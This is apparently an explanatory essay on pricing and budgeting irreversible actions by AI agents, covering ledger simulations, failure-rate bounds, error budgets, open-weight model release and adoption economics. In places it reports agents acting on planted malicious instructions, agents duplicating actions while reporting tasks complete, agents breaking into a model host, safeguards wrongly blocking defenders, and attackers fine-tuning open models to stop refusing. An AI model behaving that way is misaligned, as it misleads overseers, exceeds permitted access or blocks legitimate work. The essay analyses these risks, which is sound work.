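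A budget also gives attackers a new target. They may not be able to steal much through the ledger, but they can use up the allowance and stop everyone else's work. In one test, a rogue workflow reduced another workflow to 48% of its usual activity. Limiting the rogue workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised the other's activity to 89%. Sahoo similarly worries that an enemy could try to put drones out of action by triggering their restrictions. He suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them randomly within an approved range.

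### When many actions go wrong together

The simulation's most serious failure happened even though every order had the right charge for an ordinary day. Suppose the price alert turns out to be false, and all the agents try to cancel their orders with the same supplier. The supplier stops giving refunds, so the company recovers only 25% of each order's value instead of 75%.

If this happens to all 32 orders, the company loses 75% of $480,000, or $360,000. The ledger still shows $249,600.

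The company exceeds its limit once the shock affects 18 of the 32 orders, because those 18 lose $202,500 and the other 14 lose $52,500, for a total of $255,000. In the main simulation, the ledger let through 14% of the rush, or 17 or 18 orders. A typical run would therefore be close to the threshold, which may be why a shock of this size broke the limit in 59% of runs rather than nearly all.

Because the ledger uses a single percentage, it is too cautious when losses are independent and not cautious enough when they share a cause.

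One fix is to raise the charges when a rush begins, but the ledger must detect the rush within a few steps. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that with a five-step delay in a 50-step rush, the company still exceeded its limit in 39% of runs. With a ten-step delay, repricing made no difference. The agents propose about two and a half orders per step during the rush, so by then they have proposed about 25, which is usually more than the remaining budget would allow.

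A company could instead decide in advance which actions might fail together. For example, it could charge the full $15,000 for every order that responds to the same alert. It would then stay within its limit even if it recovered nothing, but it could place only 16 orders instead of 32. This works for causes the company anticipated, such as a shared supplier. It doesn't help with a fault in the AI model that all the agents use, unless the company treats everything they do as one group and charges the full value every time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say that finding a method between these extremes is an open problem.

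### Do real agents act together?

The simulated agents all rush to buy because the researchers made them. To find out whether real agents do the same, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked at 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. About 22% of the tool calls in those runs had an outside effect, such as a payment, a deletion or a message.

In one test, the researchers took 165 tasks with at least three recorded attempts each and treated the attempts at each task as separate agents in the same situation. The agents agreed on which kinds of outside action to take far more often than they would have by chance. In the other test, agents with different tasks read material containing the same planted malicious instruction. Across the 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each, an average of 84% of the agents took the same kind of outside action, and the lowest share for any instruction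 was 48%.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that correlated effects are the common case, but their numbers are weaker evidence for this than they appear. If three agents are all asked to cancel a booking, we would expect them all to cancel it. The categories are also broad, so two agents may count as agreeing because both sent a message, even if one message was harmless. The recordings come from separate runs, so they can't show how often a company's agents will meet the same trigger at around the same time.

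The recordings show agents taking similar actions but don't include how much anyone later recovered. Fifty agents could place the same order and lose very different amounts. The failure in 59% of runs came from a fall in recovery, and the simulation is the only evidence for that.

### Who sets the limit?

A budget for irreversible actions, like a carbon or privacy budget, depends on someone's judgement about how much harm to accept. That person may also want the work to get done. In Sahoo's proposal, the commander sets the drones' limit, decides whether to top it up, and is responsible for the success of the mission. If the drones reach their limit just before they find their target, the commander will be very tempted to top it up. The regulator can't prevent this, because it sets standards only for the scores.

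Google has for years used budgets with more separation between spending and measuring, although for a different kind of harm. Its engineers accept that an online service will sometimes fail and decide in advance how often it may do so. Under *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests has an "error budget" of 1,000 failures per million requests. According to an article published by the computing association USENIX (2015), product managers set the target, a monitoring system measures the failures, and developers can release new software as long as some of the budget remains. The people who want to spend the budget therefore don't measure how much is left. If they disagree with the measurement, Thurgood's policy sends the dispute to the chief technology officer.

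A company could divide up an irreversibility budget in the same way, but it would be harder to tell how much of it had been used. A failed request shows up in Google's records within seconds, but if an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the company may not find out for months, or ever.

The company also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler let a separate authority approve a limited number of further actions and record them separately from the ordinary budget. When this authority could approve up to 50 orders per day in the simulation, 93% of the work after the rush went ahead and the company's exposure rose by $75,000. The ordinary budget stayed the same, so an auditor could see how much extra risk the authority had accepted.

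A simulated run breaks the limit only if unapproved losses exceed it. If a manager approved every request, the company could lose a fortune and the run would still count as within budget. This is why the cap on the number of approvals matters.

A budget at least reduces how often people have to make these decisions. The gates that Waghmare and Sufi applied to recordings of ordinary work would have required approval about 1.57 times per run, so a company with a thousand runs a day would get more than 1,500 requests daily. With a budget, a person needs to review actions only when the total nears the limit.

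A single budget may not be enough, because if money and privacy share one, a day with few purchases allows more privacy leaks. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for losses that nobody can sensibly convert into one another, although their simulation uses only money. Each extra budget makes it more likely that one will run out and block an otherwise acceptable action.

### When does the budget refill?

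The company in the simulation gets a new $250,000 budget every trading day. If the budget refills at midnight, agents can use up Monday's allowance at 11:55 p.m. and Tuesday's at 12:05 a.m., which puts $500,000 at risk in ten minutes. A rolling limit prevents this by counting everything used in the previous 24 hours. Google's example error budget policy uses a rolling window of four weeks. If failures in that period exceed the budget, the team stops releasing changes, except urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its target.

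A rolling limit does little to stop a patient attacker. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated an attacker who spread transfers over three periods, with the budget refilling before each one, and 72% of the value got through. Adding a $375,000 limit across all three periods either stopped the company's work altogether or made no difference, depending on the circumstances.

Refilling the budget every day also lets permanent losses add up. If the company uses its full budget each day and loses the expected $120,000 each time, it will have lost $30 million after 250 trading days without ever exceeding its limit. That may be acceptable for a company that earns enough to cover the losses, but not when the loss is something income can't replace, such as the privacy of a hospital's patients.

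A daily budget limits how fast losses can build up, which gives people time to notice that something is wrong. Limiting total losses requires a second account that never refills.

Money could return to the budget based on actual losses, which would be a better basis than the time of day. When an order arrives and the company finds that it has lost only $1,000, the ledger could replace the original $7,800 charge with that amount, freeing $6,800. The design allows refunds when the company recovers a loss, but the simulation didn't include them, so it probably overstates how much work the ledger would block.

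### Does a budget invite people to use it up?

Large organisations often rush to spend leftover money before the year ends. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that the US federal government spends 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the year as in an average week during the rest of the year. The information technology projects it starts in that last week also get much worse quality ratings.

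An AI agent has no reason of its own to use up an irreversibility budget unless its developer has trained it to get as much done as possible, but its manager might have one. If her department used only 40% of its budget this month, she may worry about getting less next month, or may decide that enough is left for a risky clean-up of old files. Nobody has studied whether managers of AI agents do this, and none of the simulations includes a manager.

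In government, the remedy seems to be letting agencies keep what they don't spend. An earlier version of the study, Liebman and Mahoney (2013), reports that the one federal agency allowed to do this for information technology projects had no year-end rush or drop in quality. One agency isn't much evidence, and the remedy is dangerous here. If unused allowances carried over, the purchasing company would have $2.5 million available after ten quiet days, and the next false alert could cause all of it to be spent at once. The company could let a small part carry over, say one extra day's worth, and accept some waste.

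Google intends its teams to use their error budgets. Its *Embracing Risk* explains that making a service extremely reliable slows down new features and costs a great deal, while users hardly notice the difference. A team that never uses its error budget may be too careful. An unused irreversibility budget may also indicate too much caution, but only if the agents are turning down worthwhile work. If they found reversible ways to do everything, an unused budget is the best possible result.

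A limit on the total doesn't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't penalize actions within the limit. Suppose a $15,000 order would save the company $500 compared with waiting until tomorrow. Its expected loss is $3,750, so the company shouldn't place it, but at nine in the morning enough of the budget remains for the order to be approved. To prevent this, the operator also has to subtract each action's expected loss from its benefit and reject the action if the result is negative, even when none of the budget has been used.

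## Why is the cost of an irreversible action hard to estimate?

A company can subtract an order's expected loss from its benefit only if it knows how often such orders go wrong and how much it loses when they do. A company that has placed thousands of similar orders may know both from its records, but nobody has such records for most of what AI agents do.

### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

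The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

The company's own model, Claude, made these judgements from the context of each call. It had no access to the systems behind the calls, so it often couldn't determine whether a customer kept backups or whether a payment was real or part of a test. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, although they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. The sample covers only one developer's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering.

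The share of tool calls that are irreversible can also mislead an operator whose agents do different work. If a coding agent edits files 199 times and then publishes the result, and a customer service agent looks up four things and then sends an email, only two of the 205 calls are irreversible, or about 1%. But the share is 20% for the customer service agent alone, and both agents do something irreversible in every task. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents agents that make many calls per task.

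The nearest independent figures cover actions that change something, whether or not they can be undone. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 public tools for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. But many of those changes are file edits, which people can often undo. Stein also estimated use from downloads, which don't measure how often agents called a tool.

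Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry classifies 115 of its 536 tools (21%) as irreversible. This share counts each tool once, however often agents call it, so it doesn't contradict the 0.8%. Stein's trend suggests, though, that the 0.8% could soon be out of date.

Setting a charge for irreversible actions requires knowing how many of them were mistakes, as well as how many there were. Most of them may be what the user wanted. If a customer asks for an email and the agent sends it, for example, nobody needs to undo anything. Anthropic's study doesn't report how many of the 8,000 calls were mistakes.

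Records of mistakes don't show how often actions fail unless they also count the actions taken. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer logged 118 failures by coding agents, nearly all within six weeks, and classed six of them (5.1%) as destructive or risky. The total number of actions is unknown, so nobody can calculate how often the agents' actions failed in this way.

### What 300 clean trials show

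Suppose an agent has taken some action 300 times and nothing has gone wrong. If the chance of failure is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.01.$$

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives almost the same answer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use this rule when a side effect never appeared in a clinical trial.

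If a failure would cost $1 million, the bound on the expected loss is 1% of that, or $10,000 per action. Lowering the bound to $100 would take about 30,000 clean trials. An agent that takes the action ten times a day would need more than eight years to complete them.

A single failure makes the testing take longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing systems that learn by trial and error, calculates how many trials are needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. The answer is 45 if nothing fails, 77 if one trial fails and 105 if two do. By the same method, one failure would raise the number of trials needed in the example from 30,000 to about 47,000.

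The bound is an upper limit rather than a best guess. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be one in a million, and the paper on drug safety warns that the rule of three can make side effects nobody has observed look more common than they are. A different rule, from Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives a failure rate of 1 in 302 and an expected loss of about $3,300. But it assumes that before the trials, every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, which is implausible for a payment system. With so little data, the charge depends heavily on which rule the operator picks.

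The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the actions the agent will take later. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent work unattended after a person has approved ten of its actions in a row. Ten trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. If the reviewer was rejecting bad proposals, the clean record may also reflect the reviewer's judgment rather than the agent's reliability.

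For example, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 20 are wrong, and a careful reviewer rejects all 20. The company now has a record of 980 deletions without a failure, which gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. If the company then stops reviewing the agent's proposals, 2% of deletions will go wrong.

A record can also look clean because nobody noticed the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises them to check how thoroughly a trial monitored for side effects before they accept that there were none. AI agents' own reports are an unreliable way to find failures. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested what agents do when a request fails in a way that leaves its outcome unclear. In 1,279 runs, the agent carried out at least one action twice. In 90% of those runs it still reported the task as completed,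 and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

If an operator notices one failure in ten, 300 trials without a noticed failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, so the bound on the expected loss is $100,000 per action instead of $10,000.

### Losses too rare to appear in the records

So far we have assumed that every failure causes the same loss. Suppose instead that an action can cause losses of very different sizes, and that a loss ten times as large is one-fifth as likely.

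| Loss | Chance per action | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $2 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | $4 |
| $1 million | 1 in 125,000 | $8 |
| $10 million | 1 in 625,000 | $16 |
| $100 million | 1 in 3.1 million | $32 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 15.6 million | $64 |

The expected loss is $127, and three-quarters of it comes from the losses in the last two rows. Yet a company with records of a million such actions would have a 68% chance of never having seen a loss of either size. If the pattern continued indefinitely to larger losses, the expected loss would be infinite.

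In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might be like this. Because climate data are limited, scientists are unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and accounting for that uncertainty raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. Such outcomes could leave people so poor that a little extra income would be worth an enormous amount to them. In Weitzman's model, the expected value of setting aside one more dollar for the future becomes infinite unless the analyst limits how bad things can get, and the answer then depends mostly on that limit.

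William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the result depends on special assumptions about the risks and people's dislike of them. Taken literally, those assumptions also imply that society should pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of a killer asteroid. Robert Pindyck pointed out, also in 2011, that if extra income has limited value even to the very poor, a society may be willing to pay more to avoid a risk with fewer extreme outcomes than one with more of them. Neither reply makes the extreme outcomes easier to estimate.

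Operators of AI agents have an advantage over climate economists because they can often limit the possible loss themselves. For example, if an agent can pay out at most $50,000 in total, it can't lose $100 million in payments. But no comparable limit exists when an agent publishes code that other companies will build on or sends out a confidential file.

*Metis AI* argues that optimisation is the wrong approach when the cost of an error is unbounded and unrecoverable. Its example of irreversibility, a $500 million trade placed with a single keystroke, doesn't support this, because the loss could be ruinous but has a limit, and a bank could price it. Chen's theorem on the price of irreversible actions assumes that the risks are finite, so it doesn't cover the unbounded case.

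More testing helps with only part of this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to bound the chance that a system's next run will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Testers update the bound as they go and stop once it falls below a chosen level. Without any test data, the only bound that always holds is 100%, because the failures could be spread over a huge number of rare kinds. The method bounds the chance of a new kind of failure, but not how much that failure could cost.

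### Losses that fall on other people

A company's own accounts may leave out most of the loss. If the company taking the actions in the table has only $1 million, it can lose no more than that. Its expected loss is then about $17 per action, and the other $110 falls on its customers, creditors and anyone else affected.

An organization may never find out about the smaller losses its AI agents cause. Suppose a recruitment agency's AI agent sends a candidate's medical history to an employer by mistake, and the employer chooses someone else because of it. The agency's records show a delivered email and an unsuccessful application. The candidate doesn't know why she lost the job, so she doesn't complain.

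The agency can't reliably estimate its losses by scaling up the complaints it receives. If one harmed person in ten complains, it should multiply its recorded losses by ten, but it can't tell from complaints alone whether the right multiplier is ten or a thousand. It could learn more by checking a random sample of its agent's emails against what each recipient should have received, but this takes staff time and requires someone to read private messages.

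### Refund windows and lost drafts

The chance of recovery depends on when someone discovers the mistake. Suppose an agent books a $1,000 ticket that the customer can return for a full refund within 24 hours but not afterwards. If customers notice 60% of wrong bookings within a day, a wrong booking costs $400 on average. On the Friday before a holiday, when perhaps 20% notice in time, the average cost rises to $800.

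Kang and colleagues' program scores whether the refund window is open at booking, but not whether anyone will notice the mistake before the window closes. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions has the same limitation. To set a charge, the operator needs the refund terms and data on how quickly people discover mistakes.

Recovery also depends on details that the agent's request doesn't contain. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a web page, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but in Safari the box came back empty. Unsaved text in a rich text editor was lost in all three browsers. The tests differed in other ways, so the browsers alone may not explain the results. The right charge for "close tab" could therefore be zero or the value of an afternoon's writing.

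Mistakes can also become more expensive as other work builds on them. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the cost of a wrong action includes everything it sets in motion. If an agent enters the wrong delivery address, correcting it immediately costs almost nothing, but once the warehouse has sent forty parcels there, someone has to get them all back. Whoever prices the address change therefore has to anticipate those parcels.

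### Losses with no common unit

Suppose an agent can fix a billing error in two ways. It can refund everyone who might have overpaid, which would cost the company $5,000. Or it can send the customer list to a contractor to work out who overpaid, which would cost $1,000 but expose 30 people's records.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow a charge to be a list of amounts when nobody can convert the losses into one unit. The two options would then have charges of

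$$(\$5{,}000,\ 0 \text{ records}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\$1{,}000,\ 30 \text{ records}).$$

The refund costs $4,000 more but protects 30 records, so the company can't tell from the list alone which option is better. It doesn't need an exact price for privacy to decide, though. The refund is better if exposing a record is at least as bad as losing $133. If the company considers this obviously true, it can choose the refund without a more precise estimate.

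Setting separate budgets for money and exposed records postpones the comparison between them. With daily limits of $10,000 and 100 records, the agent can use either option while both budgets have room. When only 20 records remain, someone has to decide whether to expose ten more to save $4,000, which is much the same comparison. Records aren't a uniform unit either, since most people would rather reveal their email address than a diagnosis.

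### A new version resets the evidence

An operator that needs eight years of clean trials is unlikely to keep the same AI model throughout. When it changes models, it can start counting again from zero, assume that the new model fails as often as the old one, or compromise by counting each old trial as one-tenth of a new one. With that compromise, the bound on the expected loss after 30,000 clean trials of the old model would be $1,000 instead of $100, but the data don't show that one-tenth is the right fraction.

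Models differ in how they respond to irreversibility. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gave agents incomplete information and recorded whether they acted anyway. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents were 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act when the action was reversible. An operator who knows how often one model acts without enough information could badly misjudge how often another does.

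The software around the model can matter even more. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, GPT-6 Sol duplicated an action in 20% of the runs with a fault, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 23%. When the surrounding software automatically retried failed requests, both rates rose to 49%. A routine update to that software could therefore more than double the rate of duplicated actions without any change to the model.

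Comparing the old and new versions of an AI agent on the same tasks helps, but *agent-risk* (2026) points out that an accurate total can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an operator's estimate of the failure rate is two percentage points too low for deletions and two points too high for emails. The overall estimate is right if the agent does equal numbers of each, but it will be too low if the next version deletes more and emails less.

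### Setting a charge without a good estimate

One response is to estimate the cost as a range. If the chance of failure is between 0.1% and 1%, and the loss is between $100,000 and $1 million, the expected loss is between $100 and $10,000. The operator can allow an action worth $20,000 and refuse one worth $50. A person has to decide on any action worth between $100 and $10,000, so a wide range brings back many of the approval requests that a budget is meant to reduce.

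A ledger also needs a single number to compare with its limit. Chen's theory considers several models of what an action might do and bases the action's charge on the worst-case risk among them. The operator no longer has to choose the correct model, but still has to decide which models are plausible enough to include. That decision matters because a single far-fetched model can determine the charge for every action.

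A break-even calculation, like the one for Hells Canyon, avoids estimating the probability of a loss. Suppose deleting some old files would save $200, and losing something important would cost $1 million. The deletion is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below 1 in 5,000. An operator who has made 30,000 comparable deletions without such a loss has good evidence that the chance is that low. After only 300, the operator still doesn't know, and the calculation mainly shows how much evidence is missing. The calculation requires an estimate of the size of the loss, which may be harder to find than the probability.

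The operator can also set charges deliberately high, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend, and lower them as evidence comes in. But a high charge can prevent the operator from collecting that evidence. If an action is worth $500 and its charge after 300 clean trials is $10,000, the operator will not allow it a 301st time, so the charge stays at $10,000. The operator could get more evidence by testing the action on a copy of the system, or by having a person approve some real cases. Testing on a copy can show whether a deletion breaks anything, but it can't show how a customer will react to an email.

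Finally, the operator can check its charges against what it recovered. According to Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, the only ground truth about recovery is the settlement receipt, which records how a transaction ended. Their standard allows one order in twenty to cost more than its charge, so an audit of 100 independent orders should find about five that do. If it finds 12, the charges are almost certainly too low. *Insuring Every Action* similarly has operators record the difference between each charge and the actual loss, and use it to set later charges.

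Audits are slow because the last refund may take months. They cover only the actions that the system allowed, and they miss losses that produce no receipt, such as a leaked file. A hundred receipts are also far too few to estimate a loss that occurs once in a million actions.

### When to forbid an action instead

Pricing an irreversible action is useful if the operator would sometimes want the agent to take it at that price. Suppose an agent could delete a company's backups to save $20 a month in storage, but not having them when they were needed would cost $1 million. Deleting them is worthwhile only if the chance of needing them in a given month is below 1 in 50,000, and the company would need about 150,000 trials without a loss to show that the chance is that low. Forbidding the deletion costs $20 a month. Pricing it would only create a risk that someone sets the price too low, or that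 an attacker uses whatever budget is left.

A prohibition also makes sense when the possible loss is more than the operator could compensate for, especially if it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. The case for prohibition is stronger if the agent has a nearly equivalent alternative, such as moving files to an archive instead of deleting them. Prohibiting refunds makes little sense because each loss is small, records are plentiful, and a customer service agent that can't give refunds isn't very useful.

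Waghmare and Sufi's rule against unauthorised irreversible actions would cover the broadest use of 115 tools in their draft registry. One of these is a database tool whose changes they reversed using saved values. Before forbidding a whole class of actions, an operator should therefore check which of them could be undone from a saved copy.

A prohibition has to be enforceable. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, the developer's program blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite a project's shared history. The counts don't show whether the six deletions that went ahead were harmless. When a program blocks only certain commands, an agent can still delete the same files another way.

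## Can the release of a model or a society's reliance on AI be priced the same way?

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, whereas an operator who forbids an agent to delete files can lift the ban later. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. That may reduce the eventual loss, but the developer no longer controls how large it is.

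### Estimating the worst case before release

OpenAI published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Developers had often judged such models by the share of dangerous requests they refused. That share is a poor measure of the danger, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore modified the larger model as an attacker might. They rewarded it for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none, then gave it extra training in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

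OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the company's conclusion that an attacker could not bring the model up to "High", the level at which OpenAI thinks a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. The company also examined whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

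They probably overstated that amount, because they gave their own model extra training and compared it with open models that hadn't had any. Their answer to the first question could err in the other direction, because they used the best training methods OpenAI had in 2025, and an attacker can keep the weights and apply a method invented in 2030.

The tests also measured what the model could do. To turn those results into a charge, OpenAI would have needed to know how likely someone was to use the model in an attack and how much damage the attack would cause, but the worst losses are too rare to appear in any records.

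The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach. It recommends comparing each model with what is already available and testing again after any material change, such as new training data or new tools. It reserves the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones. But it notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

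Microsoft and NVIDIA have published guidance for organisations that use open models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), these organisations may have to supply safety controls that a provider would otherwise handle. A bank may well add these controls, but a criminal who downloads the same model won't.

### How much does one more model add?

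OpenAI's second question reflects the marginal-risk argument. If a new open model only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, publishing it adds little danger. It is sensible to base the charge on that added danger, since withholding a model doesn't stop anyone who can download an equivalent.

However, small additions accumulate. Suppose each new open model makes a certain kind of attack 5% easier than the best open model before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but after fifteen releases the attack is more than twice as easy. Checking each release separately has the same flaw as the approval gate that let fifty agents overspend. Comparing every model with what was available on a fixed date would show the total increase, but someone would then have to decide how to divide it among fifteen developers.

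The argument also depends on what each developer assumes about the others. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and publishing one or both would cause the same $100 million of harm. Each expects the other to publish, so each puts its own marginal cost at zero. Both publish, and nobody is charged for the $100 million. A regulator who could stop both releases shouldn't treat either one as inevitable.

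A comparison on the day of release can miss later harm too. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. If users can get around a model's safeguards, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and additional training can weaken those safeguards further.

This argument is now about models near the frontier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the question as more urgent because the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably. Open models trail by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In September, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop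 more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that models run on.

### What openness protects

A company that runs a closed model can see how people use it and cut off those who misuse it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned their accounts. Nobody could have done that if those people had been running an open model on their own computers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, a July 2026 issue of his AI newsletter, argues that open frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. He also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress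 that would create an emergency shutdown power. That power could close a company's servers but would be hard to use against thousands of private copies of an open model.

But closed models can also block defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open models instead. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities.

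Open models also tend to cost less, and a business can retrain one for its own work. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for them is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Irreversibility is an advantage here because a clinic that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or stops serving the clinic's country.

A fair account would have to include what people lose when a developer doesn't release a model. Pricing the concentration of power would be at least as speculative as pricing a cyberattack.

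A developer can offer the model on its own servers first and decide later whether to publish the weights. Publication is all or nothing, so the chance to learn more is a reason to wait. But the developer may not learn much about the main danger this way, because its customers use a model with safeguards. If a rival publishes in the meantime, the benefit of waiting shrinks further.

### The case for adopting AI slowly

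Publishing a model is a single decision, while adopting AI across an economy involves millions. Economists have tried to work out how quickly that adoption should happen. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, in which case some sectors that use it will be unable to switch back.

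In their main example, a sector should switch only if

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

*Q_N* and *Q_O* are what the sector produces in a year with the new and old technologies, so the left side is this year's gain. On the right, μ is the chance that the technology is dangerous (initially 20%), λ is the yearly chance that the disaster then arrives (5%), and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back (50%). Their product is the yearly chance of getting stuck, initially 0.5%. The square brackets contain the cost of being stuck forever, which includes the old technology's lost output and the damage beyond what the new technology produces, where δ is the ratio of damage to output. The discount rate ρ is 4%, and the old and new technologies grow at *g_O* = 2% and *g_N* = 2.6% a year.

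Suppose a disaster would cause damage equal to twice a sector's output. If the sector produces 100 with the old technology, it should switch today only if the new one produces more than 194. Because the new technology keeps improving, and each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, this sector should switch after about 29 years. Acemoglu and Lensman find that every sector should have switched after about 40 years.

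If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology is assumed to do more damage, and that damage would keep growing after the disaster. The result also depends on the growth rate being so close to the discount rate. Damage that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6% forever is worth about $71 today, but at 3.8% it is worth $500.

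Private firms switch too early in this model because they bear only some of the damage. If γ is the ratio of the damage a firm bears to its output, a yearly tax of

$$\mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta-\gamma}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N$$

corrects this. The tax is close to a charge for irreversibility, since it falls to zero if firms can always switch back. A firm that bears half the damage in the example would initially pay about 36% of its output. After 30 years without a disaster, it would pay about 9%.

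The regulator would need to know the damage in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a regulator that knows only which sectors could do the most harm should keep the technology out of those sectors for a time and let the others choose freely.

### The case for learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes one of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions. In their model, people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks it suits products like drugs, which companies can test before selling. But *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, lists harms that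 are hard to assess without real use, including misinformation and disruption to education.

Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, and there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 30. A regulator who could learn nothing would reject it, because the average result is 10 − (0.35 × 30) = −0.5. Now suppose that using AI fully for one period reveals whether it is harmful, and that people can then stop. If the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, adopting now is worth

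$$-0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.65 \times 10 = 5.35.$$

It's worth accepting a small expected loss to find out. In general, if *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and β the weight on the second period, full adoption is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below

$$\frac{(1+\beta)\,b}{d+\beta b},$$

which is about 49% here. (Gans's preprint prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its derivation gives a plus.)

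Partial use reveals harm with a probability equal to the share of uses. The table compares learning from partial use with learning from a laboratory that always detects harm by the end of the first period.

| How people learn about harm | Can they stop later? | Adopt fully now | Adopt for 46% of uses | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through use | Yes | 5.35 | 2.22 | 0 |
| Through use | No | −0.95 | 0.89 | 0 |
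| In a laboratory | Yes | 5.35 | 5.62 | 5.85 |
| In a laboratory | No | −0.95 | 2.72 | 5.85 |

If people learn only through use, they should adopt fully when they can stop later and partly when they can't. If a laboratory can find the answer, they should wait in both cases. (With a chance of harm below one-third, they should adopt immediately if they can stop later, even with a laboratory.)

The practical disagreement is narrower than this suggests. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a 2024 Project Syndicate commentary, Gans argues for small-scale experiments that identify harms while people can still limit the damage, and wants institutions to make AI adoption more reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman say that learning from early adoption could justify experiments in a few sectors.

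They give secondary schools as an example of where AI may be impossible to roll back even after it turns out to harm learning. A trial in twenty schools could show whether pupils learn less with AI, and those schools could then stop using it, but the trial couldn't show what happens when every school uses AI and employers no longer trust exam grades.

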